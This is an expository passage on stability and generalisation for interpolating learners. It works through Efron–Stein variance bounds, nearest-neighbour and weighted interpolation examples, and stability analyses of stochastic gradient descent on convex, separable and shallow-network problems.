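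The usual penalties on networks do not restore the argument either, although a penalty makes kernel methods uniformly stable. On ImageNet, the network still fitted 91% of the random labels when Zhang and colleagues used both weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Its $\gamma$ is therefore at least about 0.91. In one exception, on CIFAR-10, weight decay stopped the small AlexNet from converging on random labels.

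### Stability under the actual distribution

The obvious reply is to average over samples from the distribution at hand instead of considering the worst sample. *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective essay on the Alignment Forum, limits the random-label result in the same way. According to the essay, the result rules out complexity measures that depend only on the class of networks and data-independent properties of the algorithm.

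Averaging the change in loss distinguishes true labels from random ones in a simple example. Let inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, with label 1 above 0.5 and 0 below, and no noise. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule errs only between 0.5 and the midpoint of the nearest training inputs on either side of 0.5, an interval of average length about $1/(2n)$. With 1,000 examples, replacing one of them changes the loss at that example by 0.0005 on average. If the labels are fair coin flips instead, the average change is 0.5. The uniform stability of the rule is 1 in both cases.

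However, those two averages came from calculating the rule's risk, without using any separate fact about its sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues had conceded that weaker notions of stability do take the data into account, but said that the weakest of these is equivalent to bounding the generalisation error and had been difficult to use effectively. Five years later, in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) described extensive efforts to find tighter bounds but kept that remark unchanged. A useful data-dependent argument would have to bound the sensitivity using something easier to establish than the risk. With noisy labels, it must also measure the sensitivity somewhere other than at the replaced example.

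### A lower bound on γ

For an interpolating learner, $\ell(A(S),Z_i)=0$ for every $i$. The replacement identity then loses its second term:

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S))=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i).$$

This holds for every learner, so the identity now only restates the risk. But it has a consequence for uniform stability. The loss of $A(S)$ at $Z_i$ is zero, so the loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ there is itself the change caused by the replacement, and it cannot exceed $\gamma$. Taking expectations gives

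$$R^*\le\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S))\le\gamma.$$

With label noise, $R^*$ is positive and does not depend on $n$, so no interpolating learner has $\gamma$ tending to zero.

The true lower bound is usually much larger than $R^*$. Suppose there are two labels, no two inputs coincide, and each label flips with probability 0.001. Every labelling can then occur, so a learner that always interpolates must fit all of them. It would therefore also interpolate if the labels were fair coin flips, for which the Bayes risk is 1/2, so $\gamma\ge1/2$ for the classification loss. This holds even if the maximum in the definition of $\gamma$ runs only over samples that the true distribution can produce, because label noise, however little, makes every labelling possible.

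This settles what the diverging bound for kernel methods left open: no better proof could show that $\gamma$ vanishes for a kernel interpolator that fits noisy labels. The same reasoning makes Bousquet and Elisseeff's view of stable learners exact. For any learner the expected gap is at most $\gamma$ and the risk is at least $R^*$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,R_S(A(S))\ge R^*-\gamma.$$

If the Bayes risk is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.01, the average training error must be at least 0.09.

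Averaging does not remove the obstacle if one measures the change in loss at the replaced example. For an interpolating learner, the mean absolute change there equals the expected risk, or the expected leave-one-out error if the example is deleted rather than replaced. Training-point sensitivity can therefore be used to estimate the learner's risk, but it cannot be small when labels are noisy.

Other kinds of bound on the gap have the same problem, including those that use conditional mutual information. Suppose $2n$ examples are arranged in $n$ pairs and the learner is trained on one randomly chosen member of each pair. Let $I$ be the amount of information, in nats (natural-logarithm units), that the trained model provides about which members were chosen. The expected gap is then at most $\sqrt{2I/n}$ for losses between 0 and 1. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They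 Express*, points out that $I$ must therefore be at least $n(R^*)^2/2$ for every interpolating learner, so the bound on the gap is never below $R^*$, however well the learner predicts.

Good interpolating learners differ from bad ones in their excess risk. For two classes, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability of label 1 at input $x$. Gonon (2026), in *at interpolation, generalization is distance to Bayes*, gives a short proof that any classifier's excess risk is the average of $|2\eta(X)-1|$, with inputs where it agrees with the best classifier counted as zero. If labels are flipped with a constant probability of 0.1, the excess risk is 0.8 times the probability that the two classifiers disagree at a fresh input. When the inputs have a continuous distribution, a fresh input has zero probability of matching a training input, so a learner can reproduce every wrong label and still agree with the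 best classifier almost everywhere.

### Variance at a fresh point

Squared loss allows a simple link between fresh-point sensitivity and excess risk. Let $f^*(x)$ be the mean label at input $x$, which is the best prediction, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the learner's prediction at $x$ averaged over samples. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S))-R^*=\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f(X)-f^*(X))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_S A(S)(X)\big].$$

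The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction at a new input varies from sample to sample. The Efron–Stein inequality, named after two statisticians, bounds the variance by the effects of single replacements:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}_S A(S)(X)\big]\le\frac n2\,\beta_2.$$

To prove it, fix an input $x$ and write $g(S)=A(S)(x)$. Let $S'$ be an independent second sample, and let $S_k$ be $S$ with its first $k$ examples replaced by those of $S'$, so that $S_0=S$ and $S_n=S'$. Since $g(S)$ and $g(S')$ are independent and have the same distribution,

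$$\operatorname{Var}g(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[g(S)(g(S)-g(S'))\big]=\sum_{k=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[g(S)(g(S_{k-1})-g(S_k))\big].$$

$S_{k-1}$ and $S_k$ differ only in the $k$-th example. Exchanging $Z_k$ and $Z_k'$ leaves the expectation unchanged, but it turns $g(S)$ into $g(S^{(k)})$ and reverses the sign of the inner bracket. Averaging the two versions shows that the $k$-th term equals

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S)-g(S^{(k)}))(g(S_{k-1})-g(S_k))\big].$$

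Both factors are the effect of replacing the $k$-th example, so they have the same distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the term is at most $\frac12\mathbb{E}[(g(S)-g(S^{(k)}))^2]$. Summing over $k$ and averaging over $x$ gives the result for a learner that ignores the order of its examples. For other learners, $\beta_2$ should be an average over the $n$ positions.

The excess risk therefore tends to zero if the bias tends to zero and $\beta_2$ shrinks faster than $1/n$. The argument also holds when the training error is zero.

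The factor $n/2$ is exact for averages. If a learner returns the mean of $n$ labels with variance $\sigma^2$, one replacement changes the mean by $(Y_i-Y_i')/n$, so $\beta_2=2\sigma^2/n^2$ and the bound equals the variance of the mean, $\sigma^2/n$. For other learners the bound can be very loose. Suppose a prediction includes a term of size $n^{-1/4}$ whose sign depends on whether the number of 1s in the sample is odd or even. The variance of that term is at most $n^{-1/2}$, which tends to zero, but a replacement that changes a label always reverses the sign, so $n\beta_2$ grows without limit. The condition on $\beta_2$ is therefore sufficient, but a learner can violate it and still predict well.

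It also places no limit on the bias. Kutin and Niyogi's memorising rule fits its training data exactly, answers 1 at every new input and has $\beta_2=0$, but it predicts well only if 1 is usually the right answer.

### One nearest neighbour

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule is an example where $\beta_2$ is of order exactly $1/n$. To keep the numbers exact, suppose the correct label is 0 everywhere and each label flips to 1 with probability $p=0.1$.

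Together, $S$ and the replacement $Z_i'$ contain $n+1$ examples, each equally likely to be the closest to a fresh input $X$. If the closest is $Z_i$ or $Z_i'$, replacing $Z_i$ changes the nearest neighbour, because that example is in only one of the two samples. Any other example is in both samples, so if it is the closest, it remains the nearest neighbour. The probability that replacing $Z_i$ changes the nearest neighbour is therefore $2/(n+1)$.

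The old and the new neighbour have independent labels, which differ with probability $2p(1-p)=0.18$. Hence

$$\beta_2=\frac{2}{n+1}\cdot 0.18=\frac{0.36}{n+1}.$$

With 10,000 examples this is 0.000036, which looks very stable, but the risk stays at 0.18 for every $n$. This is because the prediction at a fresh input is a single noisy label, which differs from the noisy label to be predicted with probability 0.18. The Efron–Stein bound is consistent with this, since its limit on the variance, $(n/2)\beta_2$, tends to 0.18, while the actual variance is $p(1-p)=0.09$.

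For predictions of 0 or 1, squared loss and classification loss are equal, but the lowest possible risk differs. In classification it is 0.1, so the excess risk is 0.08. Under squared loss it is 0.09, achieved by predicting the mean label, 0.1, so the excess risk is also 0.09. If the correct label varies over regions of the input space, the same figures hold in the limit, because a fresh input's nearest neighbours eventually lie in its own region. Belkin and colleagues give the general limit of the risk as the average of $2\eta(X)(1-\eta(X))$.

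A sensitivity of order $1/n$ is enough to guarantee a good estimate of the nearest-neighbour rule's risk, even though that risk is nearly twice the lowest possible. Deleting one example changes the rule's prediction at a fresh input with probability $0.18/n$, so Devroye and Wagner's inequality bounds the mean squared difference between leave-one-out error and risk by about $1.04/n$. With 10,000 examples, the leave-one-out error is typically within about 0.01 of the risk.

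### Averaging over many neighbours

Averaging the labels of $k$ neighbours reduces the variance. One replacement changes the set of neighbours about $k$ times as often, with probability near $2k/n$, but it exchanges only one of the $k$ labels, so the squared change is $k^2$ times smaller. Together these effects divide $\beta_2$ by $k$, so $(n/2)\beta_2$ becomes about $0.18/k$, which tends to zero if $k$ grows with $n$. The bias also vanishes if $k/n$ tends to zero and the mean label varies smoothly, because the neighbours then get closer to the input.

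A plain average over $k$ neighbours does not interpolate, since at a training input it mixes that input's label with $k-1$ others. Belkin and colleagues obtained exact fitting by using weights that become infinite as the distance goes to zero. A simple choice is to give a neighbour at distance $r$ the weight $r^{-\delta}$. As $x$ approaches a training input, that input's weight swamps the rest and the prediction tends to its label. At a typical fresh input, however, no neighbour is close enough to dominate. If the inputs have $d$ coordinates, spread evenly around $x$, and $\delta$ is below $d/2$, the variance of the weighted average is approximately

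$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\cdot\frac{(d-\delta)^2}{d(d-2\delta)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the labels. For $d=2$ and $\delta=1/2$ the second factor is 1.125, so exact fitting raises the variance by only an eighth. The permitted range of $\delta$ widens with the dimension, in line with Belkin and colleagues' finding that higher dimensions make the conditions on the weights less restrictive.

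They proved that their weighted rule is consistent in every dimension, meaning that its risk tends to the Bayes risk, and that in regression it converges at the best possible rate under standard smoothness assumptions. They say that an earlier rule by Devroye and colleagues, the Hilbert kernel estimate, is also consistent, but that no rates were known for any interpolating predictor. Their proofs analyse the risk directly instead of bounding the generalisation gap, using the fact that each prediction depends mostly on nearby labels.

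The next table compares three interpolating learners on the same problem, with two-dimensional inputs, correct label 0, $p=0.1$ and 10,000 examples. The third learner returns the mean of all the labels, except at training inputs, where it returns the recorded label. The table uses squared loss, and its figures for the weighted rule are approximate.

| Learner | Mean squared change at the replaced input | $\beta_2$ | $(n/2)\beta_2$ | Excess risk |
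|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-nearest-neighbour | 0.180 | $3.6\times10^{-5}$ | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Weighted, $k=100$, $\delta=1/2$ | 0.091 | $3.0\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0015 | 0.0010 |
| Mean label with memorised exceptions | 0.090 | $1.8\times10^{-9}$ | 0.000009 | 0.000009 |

Because these learners interpolate, the change at the replaced input equals the risk and cannot fall below the noise variance of 0.09. It differs by a factor of two between the best and worst learners, while fresh-point sensitivity differs by a factor of 20,000. The third learner works only because the correct label is the same everywhere, but it shows that exact fitting by itself puts no useful lower limit on $\beta_2$.

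Simplicial interpolation, another construction from the same paper, falls between using one neighbour and using many. It divides the space between the training inputs into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) and interpolates linearly between the $d+1$ corners of each. If one corner has a wrong label and the others are right, the nearest-neighbour rule errs on roughly $1/d$ of the region and the simplicial rule on $1/2^d$, which in ten dimensions is about a tenth against less than a thousandth. For a fresh input drawn uniformly from the region, the variance of the interpolated value is $2\sigma^2/(d+2)$. This doesn't depend on $n$, because each prediction averages only $d+1$ labels however large the sample is. The rule is therefore not consistent in any fixed dimension, though it comes close when the dimension is high.

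In all these rules, a classifier based on the fitted function gives the wrong answer in a small region around every mislabelled training input. Belkin and colleagues argue that as the sample grows, these regions come arbitrarily close to every input while their total probability tends to zero, at least for the consistent rules. A random test point rarely falls into one, but a deliberate search near a given input can find one.

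### Label flips at fresh inputs

For classifiers there is an analogous bound on flips of the predicted label. Let $\beta(x)$ be the largest probability, over the $n$ positions, that one replacement changes the predicted label at $x$. With two classes, let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that a classifier trained on a random sample departs from its own most frequent prediction at $x$. Nikolaou uses the Efron–Stein inequality to prove, for learners without internal randomness, that

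$$\pi(x)\le n\,\beta(x).$$

A more elementary argument gives the same bound. Replacing the examples in $S$ one at a time turns it into an independent sample $S'$. Each replacement changes the prediction at $x$ with probability at most $\beta(x)$, so the predictions from $S$ and $S'$ differ with probability at most $n\beta(x)$. These two predictions are independent, so they differ with probability $2\pi(x)(1-\pi(x))$, which is at least $\pi(x)$ because $\pi(x)$ is at most 1/2.

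Nikolaou derives a formula in which an input $x$ contributes $|2\eta(x)-1|\,\pi(x)$ to the excess risk if the most frequent prediction at $x$ is correct. If that prediction is wrong, the contribution is $|2\eta(x)-1|\,(1-\pi(x))$, so a more stable learner does worse. For the nearest-neighbour rule with $p=0.1$, $\pi(x)$ is 0.1 and the excess risk is $0.8\times0.1=0.08$, as before, while $n\beta(x)$ tends to 0.36.

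Interpolators of noisy labels can be stable enough for the bound to be informative, as an example in Nikolaou's own paper shows. Nikolaou nevertheless regards the bound as informative mainly for regularised learners, arguing that interpolators of noisy labels cannot be stable enough because replacing a training point near $x$ flips the prediction there. That describes the nearest-neighbour rule well, but not interpolators in general. In the example, each input consists of 16 irrelevant bits and a feature with eight possible values. The label depends only on the feature and flips with probability 0.2 or 0.1, depending on the feature's value. A learner that Nikolaou calls memorise-and-smooth returns the recorded label at training inputs and, at any other input, the majority label among training examples with the same feature value.

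With 4,096 examples, about 512 vote at each fresh input, and ties are unlikely enough to ignore. A replacement then matters only if the old or the new example has a wrong label and coincides with the fresh input, which is one of $2^{19}$ possibilities. Averaged over inputs, $n\beta(x)$ is about 0.002. Nikolaou proves that this learner's risk tends to the Bayes risk if the number of irrelevant bits grows fast enough with $n$. Under the same condition, $n\beta(x)$ tends to zero. The remark about interpolators holds for uniform stability, where the test point may be the replaced example.

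Nikolaou compares this learner with four others on the same task. All five fit the training labels, apart from a few repeated inputs with conflicting labels. An exact interpolator must retain all the label noise in its sample, about 2,437 bits here, so we cannot use the amount retained to tell the learners apart. The table instead gives the entropy of each learner's prediction at a fresh input when it is retrained on new samples. This entropy is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction, and 1 bit if both labels are equally likely.

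| Learner | Entropy at a fresh input (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

A full-depth tree reproduces individual noisy labels in its predictions, much as the nearest-neighbour rule does. A forest averages over many trees, which reduces the excess risk from 0.131 to 0.005, and it still fits the training labels.

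In these comparisons, variation between samples accounts for nearly all the excess risk. Across 72 synthetic configurations with noisy labels and interpolating learners, inputs where the most frequent prediction was wrong contributed about 4% of it on average. This evidence covers only flexible classifiers on small artificial tasks. For regression, Nikolaou warns that interpolation does not keep the bias small, so low variance at fresh inputs is much weaker evidence of low risk.

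## Gradient descent that reaches zero loss, 2016 to 2026

For rules that average neighbouring labels, one can read off which predictions a replacement changes. Neural networks allow no such shortcut, because they fit their training data through many thousands of small adjustments, each depending on all the earlier ones. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, keeps a vector of parameters $w_t$. At each step it picks a training example $Z_{i_t}$ at random and moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the loss on that example fastest:

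$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t\nabla\ell(w_t,Z_{i_t}).$$

Here $\ell(w,z)$ is the loss at $z$ of the predictor with parameters $w$, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. Each pass over the sample takes $n$ steps.

### Two runs with the same random choices

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded the uniform stability of this method by comparing a run on $S$ with a run on $S^{(i)}$. Both runs start from the same parameters and pick the same position in the sample at every step. This is a coupling because sharing the random choices doesn't change the distribution of either run. The remaining step is to bound the distance $\Delta_t$ between the two parameter vectors, $w_t$ and $w_t'$.

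Assume that the loss on each example is convex in the parameters and that its gradient has length at most $L$, so the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move. Assume also that the loss is $M$-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most $M$ times that distance, and that no step size exceeds $2/M$.

With probability $1-1/n$, a step uses an example that both samples share. Let $u=w_t-w_t'$, and let $g$ be the difference between the two gradients. Convexity and smoothness together imply $\langle g,u\rangle\ge\|g\|^2/M$, so

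$$\|u-\alpha_t g\|^2=\|u\|^2-2\alpha_t\langle g,u\rangle+\alpha_t^2\|g\|^2\le\|u\|^2-\alpha_t\Big(\frac2M-\alpha_t\Big)\|g\|^2\le\|u\|^2.$$

A shared example therefore never drives the two vectors apart. With probability $1/n$ the step uses the altered example. Each vector then moves by at most $\alpha_tL$, and the distance grows by at most $2\alpha_tL$. On average, $\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_{t+1}\le\mathbb{E}\,\Delta_t+2L\alpha_t/n$. Adding this up over $T$ steps and multiplying by $L$ gives

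$$\gamma\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t.$$

With 10,000 examples, $L=1$ and a step size of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten. After fifty passes it reaches 1, so it rules out nothing when losses lie between 0 and 1.

A penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ stops this growth. Each step on a shared example then shrinks the distance between the two runs by a constant factor, which reduces the effect of earlier differences. As a result, $\gamma$ is at most $L^2/(\lambda n)$ for any number of steps, where $L$ now includes the gradient of the penalty. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for the exact minimiser has the same form, so it is also weak when $\lambda$ is small.

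Without convexity, a shared step can multiply the distance by as much as $1+\alpha_tM$, and these factors compound. Hardt and colleagues contain the growth by letting the step size fall at least as fast as $c/t$. They also use the fact that the two runs are identical until the altered example first comes up, which usually takes a large part of the first pass. For losses between 0 and 1, they obtain

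$$\gamma\le\frac{1+1/(Mc)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac1{Mc+1}}\,T^{\frac{Mc}{Mc+1}}.$$

With $L=M=c=1$ and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 0.09 after ten passes. But the step sizes add up to only about 12, compared with 1,000 for ten passes at a constant 0.01. With $c=10$, the bound is above 1. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, point out that steps that shrink this quickly do not guarantee a low training error.

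In experiments, networks were more stable than this theory suggests. Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same random seed on samples that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' parameters grew more slowly than the number of steps, although the theory allowed exponential growth. This distance tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap. On CIFAR-10, with constant steps and no regularisation, halving the step size roughly halved the gap. Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum, which adds a share of the previous step to each new one, might speed up training but worsen generalisation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses part of this concern by bounding the momentum terms with weighted sums of gradient quantities.

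### Why zero training loss strains the bound

The bound grows with the sum of the step sizes, and reaching zero loss can require a large sum. One case is a linear classifier with a single parameter $w$ and the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, where labels $y$ are $+1$ or $-1$ and $yx=1$ for every example. If $w$ starts at zero and the step sizes are small and add up to $s$, then $w+e^w=s+1$ and the loss is about $1/s$. Reducing the loss to 0.0001 therefore requires step sizes that add up to about 10,000. With 10,000 examples, the bound on $\gamma$ is then 2, although all the examples are identical and the true gap is zero.

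With noisy labels, the step sizes must have a large sum before the training loss can reach zero, because any learner's expected training loss is at least $R^*-\gamma$. If the Bayes risk is 0.1, $L=1$ and $n$ is 10,000, the sum must be at least 500. At 0.01 per step, that takes at least five passes over the data.

Taking more and smaller steps does not avoid the problem. Hardt and colleagues prove a guarantee for any number of passes by choosing the step size to suit $T$. If the best fit to the sample always lies within distance $D$ of the starting point, the average $\bar w_T$ of the parameter vectors satisfies

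$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\bar w_T)\le\mathbb{E}\min_w R_S(w)+\frac{DL}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{n+2T}{T}}.$$

As $T$ grows, the last term falls towards $\sqrt2\,DL/\sqrt n$. If the labels are noisy and the minimal training loss is zero, this limit alone must be at least $R^*$, so $D$ is at least $R^*\sqrt n/(\sqrt2L)$, or about 7 in the example above. The distance from the starting point to an exact fit of noisy labels therefore grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt n$, which keeps this guarantee from improving as the sample grows.

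### Gradients that shrink with the loss

The constant $L$ covers the largest gradient anywhere, including parameters that training never visits. For the squared loss with unbounded parameters it is infinite. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replaced it with a quantity that falls during training. If a loss is non-negative and $M$-smooth, a step of size $1/M$ against the gradient lowers it by at least $\|\nabla\ell\|^2/(2M)$. The loss cannot drop below zero, so

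$$\|\nabla\ell(w,z)\|^2\le 2M\,\ell(w,z).$$

The altered example therefore moves the parameters little once its loss is small. Repeating the argument with shared random choices, but averaging over samples and over the position of the altered example, bounds the mean distance between the two runs by

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2M}}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{R_S(w_t)}.$$

Suppose now that some $w^*$ has zero risk. It then has zero loss on every training example, and with a constant step $\alpha\le1/(2M)$ each update satisfies

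$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2\le\|w_t-w^*\|^2-\alpha\,\ell(w_t,Z_{i_t}).$$

Summing over all steps from $w_0=0$ shows that the losses met during training, multiplied by $\alpha$, add up to at most $\|w^*\|^2$, however long training lasts. Lei and Ying use the mean squared distance, for which their bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|w_T-w_T^{(i)}\|^2\Big]\le\frac{8eM\alpha}{n}\Big(1+\frac Tn\Big)\|w^*\|^2,$$

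where $w_T^{(i)}$ comes from training on $S^{(i)}$. The expected gap is at most the expected training loss plus $M$ times this quantity. After about $n$ steps both are of order $1/n$, and so is the risk of the averaged parameters. With $M=\|w^*\|=1$ and 10,000 examples, the constants give a risk of at most 0.0026. The earlier guarantee gives no better than 0.014 with $D=L=1$.

This low-noise rate requires a convex, smooth and non-negative loss, a number of steps proportional to $n$, and a predictor whose risk is zero or at most of order $1/n$. If the lowest risk is a positive constant, Lei and Ying's rate returns to $1/\sqrt n$. Longer training also still weakens the bound, because the factor $1+T/n$ grows with each pass.

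The number of steps need not matter when a full-sample update always brings two parameter vectors closer by a constant factor. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) covers this case for a version of stochastic gradient descent that rescales the gradient differently in different directions. Repeated passes make the parameters depend on examples that will be used again, so analyses usually rely on a uniform bound on gradients. The paper avoids that bound and obtains a mean squared distance of order $1/n^2$ for any number of steps, provided the step size is at most $1/n$ and the sample is large enough.

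With noisy labels, no such bound can make the parameter distance vanish for an interpolating learner. At zero loss, the gradient at each training example is zero too, so by smoothness

$$R^*\le\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S))\le\frac M2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|A(S)-A(S^{(i)})\|^2\Big],$$

where $A(S)$ stands for the learned parameters. Closeness in parameters is therefore too much to ask of such a learner, even when its predictions at fresh inputs hardly change.

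### Linear classifiers on separable data

The logistic loss approaches zero only as the parameters grow, so no predictor with finite parameters has zero risk. Schliserman and Koren (2022) extended the argument to this case in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*. They assume that inputs have length at most 1 and that the classes are separable with margin $\mu$, meaning that some unit vector $v$ satisfies $y\,v\cdot x\ge\mu$ for every example the distribution can produce. Scaling $v$ to length $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\mu$ then makes the loss at most $\varepsilon$ on every example.

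Their second ingredient is that the gradient of the logistic loss is no longer than the loss itself, which for small losses is much stronger than the general bound by its square root. For ordinary gradient descent, which uses the average gradient over the whole sample at each step, deleting example $i$ removes a push of at most $\alpha\,\ell(w_t,Z_i)/n$ from step $t$. Shared terms still cannot increase the distance. Averaging over $i$ gives

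$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|w_T-w_T^{\setminus i}\|\le\frac\alpha n\sum_{t=1}^T R_S(w_t),$$

where $w_T^{\setminus i}$ comes from training without example $i$. A standard optimisation argument shows that $\alpha$ times the sum of training losses is at most about $2(\ln T)^2/\mu^2$. The expected gap is thus of order $(\ln T)^2/(\mu^2n)$, and the training loss is of order $(\ln T)^2/(\mu^2T)$. In the one-parameter example, the losses times the step sizes add up to only about 10, and the bound on the gap is 0.002 instead of 2.

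The next table uses the constants in the proofs, with 10,000 examples and steps of 1/2.

| Steps | Bound from the sum of step sizes | Bound from training losses, margin 0.5 | Same, margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.14 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.31 | 7.6 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.54 | 13.6 |

Training longer now loosens the bound only slightly, but the bound depends heavily on the margin. At a margin of 0.1, getting the bound below 0.1 would take roughly a million examples.

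The guarantee also depends on how fast the loss decays. If the loss falls only like $x^{-a}$ as the classifier becomes more confident, the parameters must move much further, and Schliserman and Koren's bound is best at $T=n$ and worsens after that. For $a=1$, the bound on the risk at $T=n$ is of order $n^{-1/3}$. The usual alternative explanation, that gradient descent eventually finds a classifier with a large margin, gives only a vacuous bound on the fully trained classifier for this loss. Early stopping therefore improves the guarantee, even without noise. *Tight Risk Bounds for Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Schliserman and Koren, 2023) proves matching upper and lower bounds on the risk for smooth losses with any rate of decay.

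### Shallow networks

A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, but it is nearly convex when the network is very wide. Richards and Kuzborskij study networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units, a smooth bounded activation function and squared loss, trained by gradient descent on the hidden layer. The most negative curvature of the training loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. Over $T$ steps, each shared update can therefore multiply the squared distance between two runs by at most about $1+\alpha\sqrt{\alpha T/m}$, and the total growth stays bounded if $m$ is at least of order $(\alpha T)^3$.

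Bounding the training loss as well requires a width of order $(\alpha T)^5$. If $\alpha T$ is 100, the two width conditions require about a million and ten billion hidden units respectively, ignoring constants. Under these conditions, when $\alpha T$ is at most of order $n$, the expected gap is of order $\|\hat W-W_0\|^2/n$, where $W_0$ is the starting point and $\hat W$ is the nearest set of parameters that fits the sample exactly. The result is useful only if $\hat W$ is close to $W_0$.

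Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, reduced the width required for the logistic loss. They noticed that the negative curvature is at most of order $R_S(w)/\sqrt m$, so the problem becomes closer to convex as the training loss falls. The total stretching then depends on the sum of training losses divided by $\sqrt m$, and that sum grows only like $(\ln T)^2$. They assumed that the network's linear approximation at its starting point, known as the neural tangent kernel, separates the data with margin $\mu$. A width of order $(\ln T)^4/\mu^4$ is then enough for a generalisation gap of order $(\ln T)^2/(\mu^2n)$, almost the same as for a linear classifier.

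The constants alongside the logarithm are large. With 10,000 steps, a margin of 0.5 and the constants for inputs and activation set to 1, their theorem requires about 470 million hidden units. The margin can also be small. In one of their examples, called "noisy XOR", the label depends on two of $d$ coordinates and the others are random signs. The noise is only in these irrelevant coordinates, and every label is correct. The margin is of order $1/d$, and after about $n$ steps the bound on the risk is of order $d^3/n$ for a network with width of order $d^6$.

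Richards and Kuzborskij allow wrong labels and handle them by stopping gradient descent early. They take $T=n^a$ steps with $a$ below 1, and assume that a wide enough network can represent the best predictor at a fixed distance from the starting point. The risk then tends to the noise level, but so does the training loss, so the network does not interpolate. According to *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (2026), the wider literature is similarly divided between stability analyses, which give fast rates in realisable or interpolating settings, and results on benign overfitting, which come from the kernel limit and depend on the kernel's spectrum and the label noise.

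### Losses with corners

All these positive results assume a smooth loss. The absolute error $|w\cdot x-y|$ is convex but has a corner where the prediction is exact, and a step on a shared example can move two runs further apart near that corner. Suppose the loss is $|w|$, the step size is 0.01, and the two runs are at 0.001 and $-0.001$. After one step, both have overshot zero and are at $-0.009$ and 0.009, so the distance between them has grown from 0.002 to 0.018. In general, each shared step can add up to $4\alpha^2L^2$ to the squared distance, which allows a distance of up to $2\alpha L\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. For one pass ($T=n$) with $\alpha=1/\sqrt n$, this bound is $2L$ for every sample size.

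Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, showed that such instability can produce a large generalisation gap. They studied a single pass over the data with steps of order $1/\sqrt n$. Because every step uses a fresh example, a classical argument guarantees a risk within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the lowest possible. They nevertheless constructed a convex problem in which the training loss stays a constant amount above the risk.

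Each example in their construction is a string of zeros and ones, with ones very rare. One part of the loss is the length of the parameter vector, counting only the coordinates where the example has a one. There are so many coordinates that at every step $t$, some coordinate has a one in all the earlier examples and a zero in all the later ones. A second part of the loss, which is built from maxima and so has many corners, makes step $t$ move along such a coordinate. This raises the loss on all the earlier examples, and no later example corrects it. At the end, with $\alpha=1/\sqrt n$, the first part of the loss averages about 2/3 on the training examples but is close to zero on a new one.

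The replacement identity implies that this learner is unstable even in the weakest sense, average replace-one stability, yet its risk is nearly optimal. Gradient descent can therefore predict well without being stable. The construction needs more than $2^n$ dimensions, but *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) obtains a gap of the same order in a dimension roughly proportional to $n$. The gap also depends on the order of the examples. Koren and colleagues prove that if each step instead draws an example from the sample with replacement, a suitable average of the parameters has a gap of order at most $1/\sqrt n$, although uniform stability still fails.

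Further passes can harm the risk itself. The 2025 paper shows that with steps of order $1/\sqrt n$, which are optimal for one pass, the excess risk can reach a constant after just one more. From the second pass onwards, its worst case is of order

$$\frac1{\alpha T}+\alpha\sqrt T.$$

The best step size is of order $T^{-3/4}$, which gives an excess risk of order $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ steps. Returning to the one-pass rate of $1/\sqrt n$ therefore takes about $n^2$ steps, which Lei and Ying had already proved to be enough at this step size. With 10,000 examples, that means 10,000 passes over the data with a step size of about one millionth.

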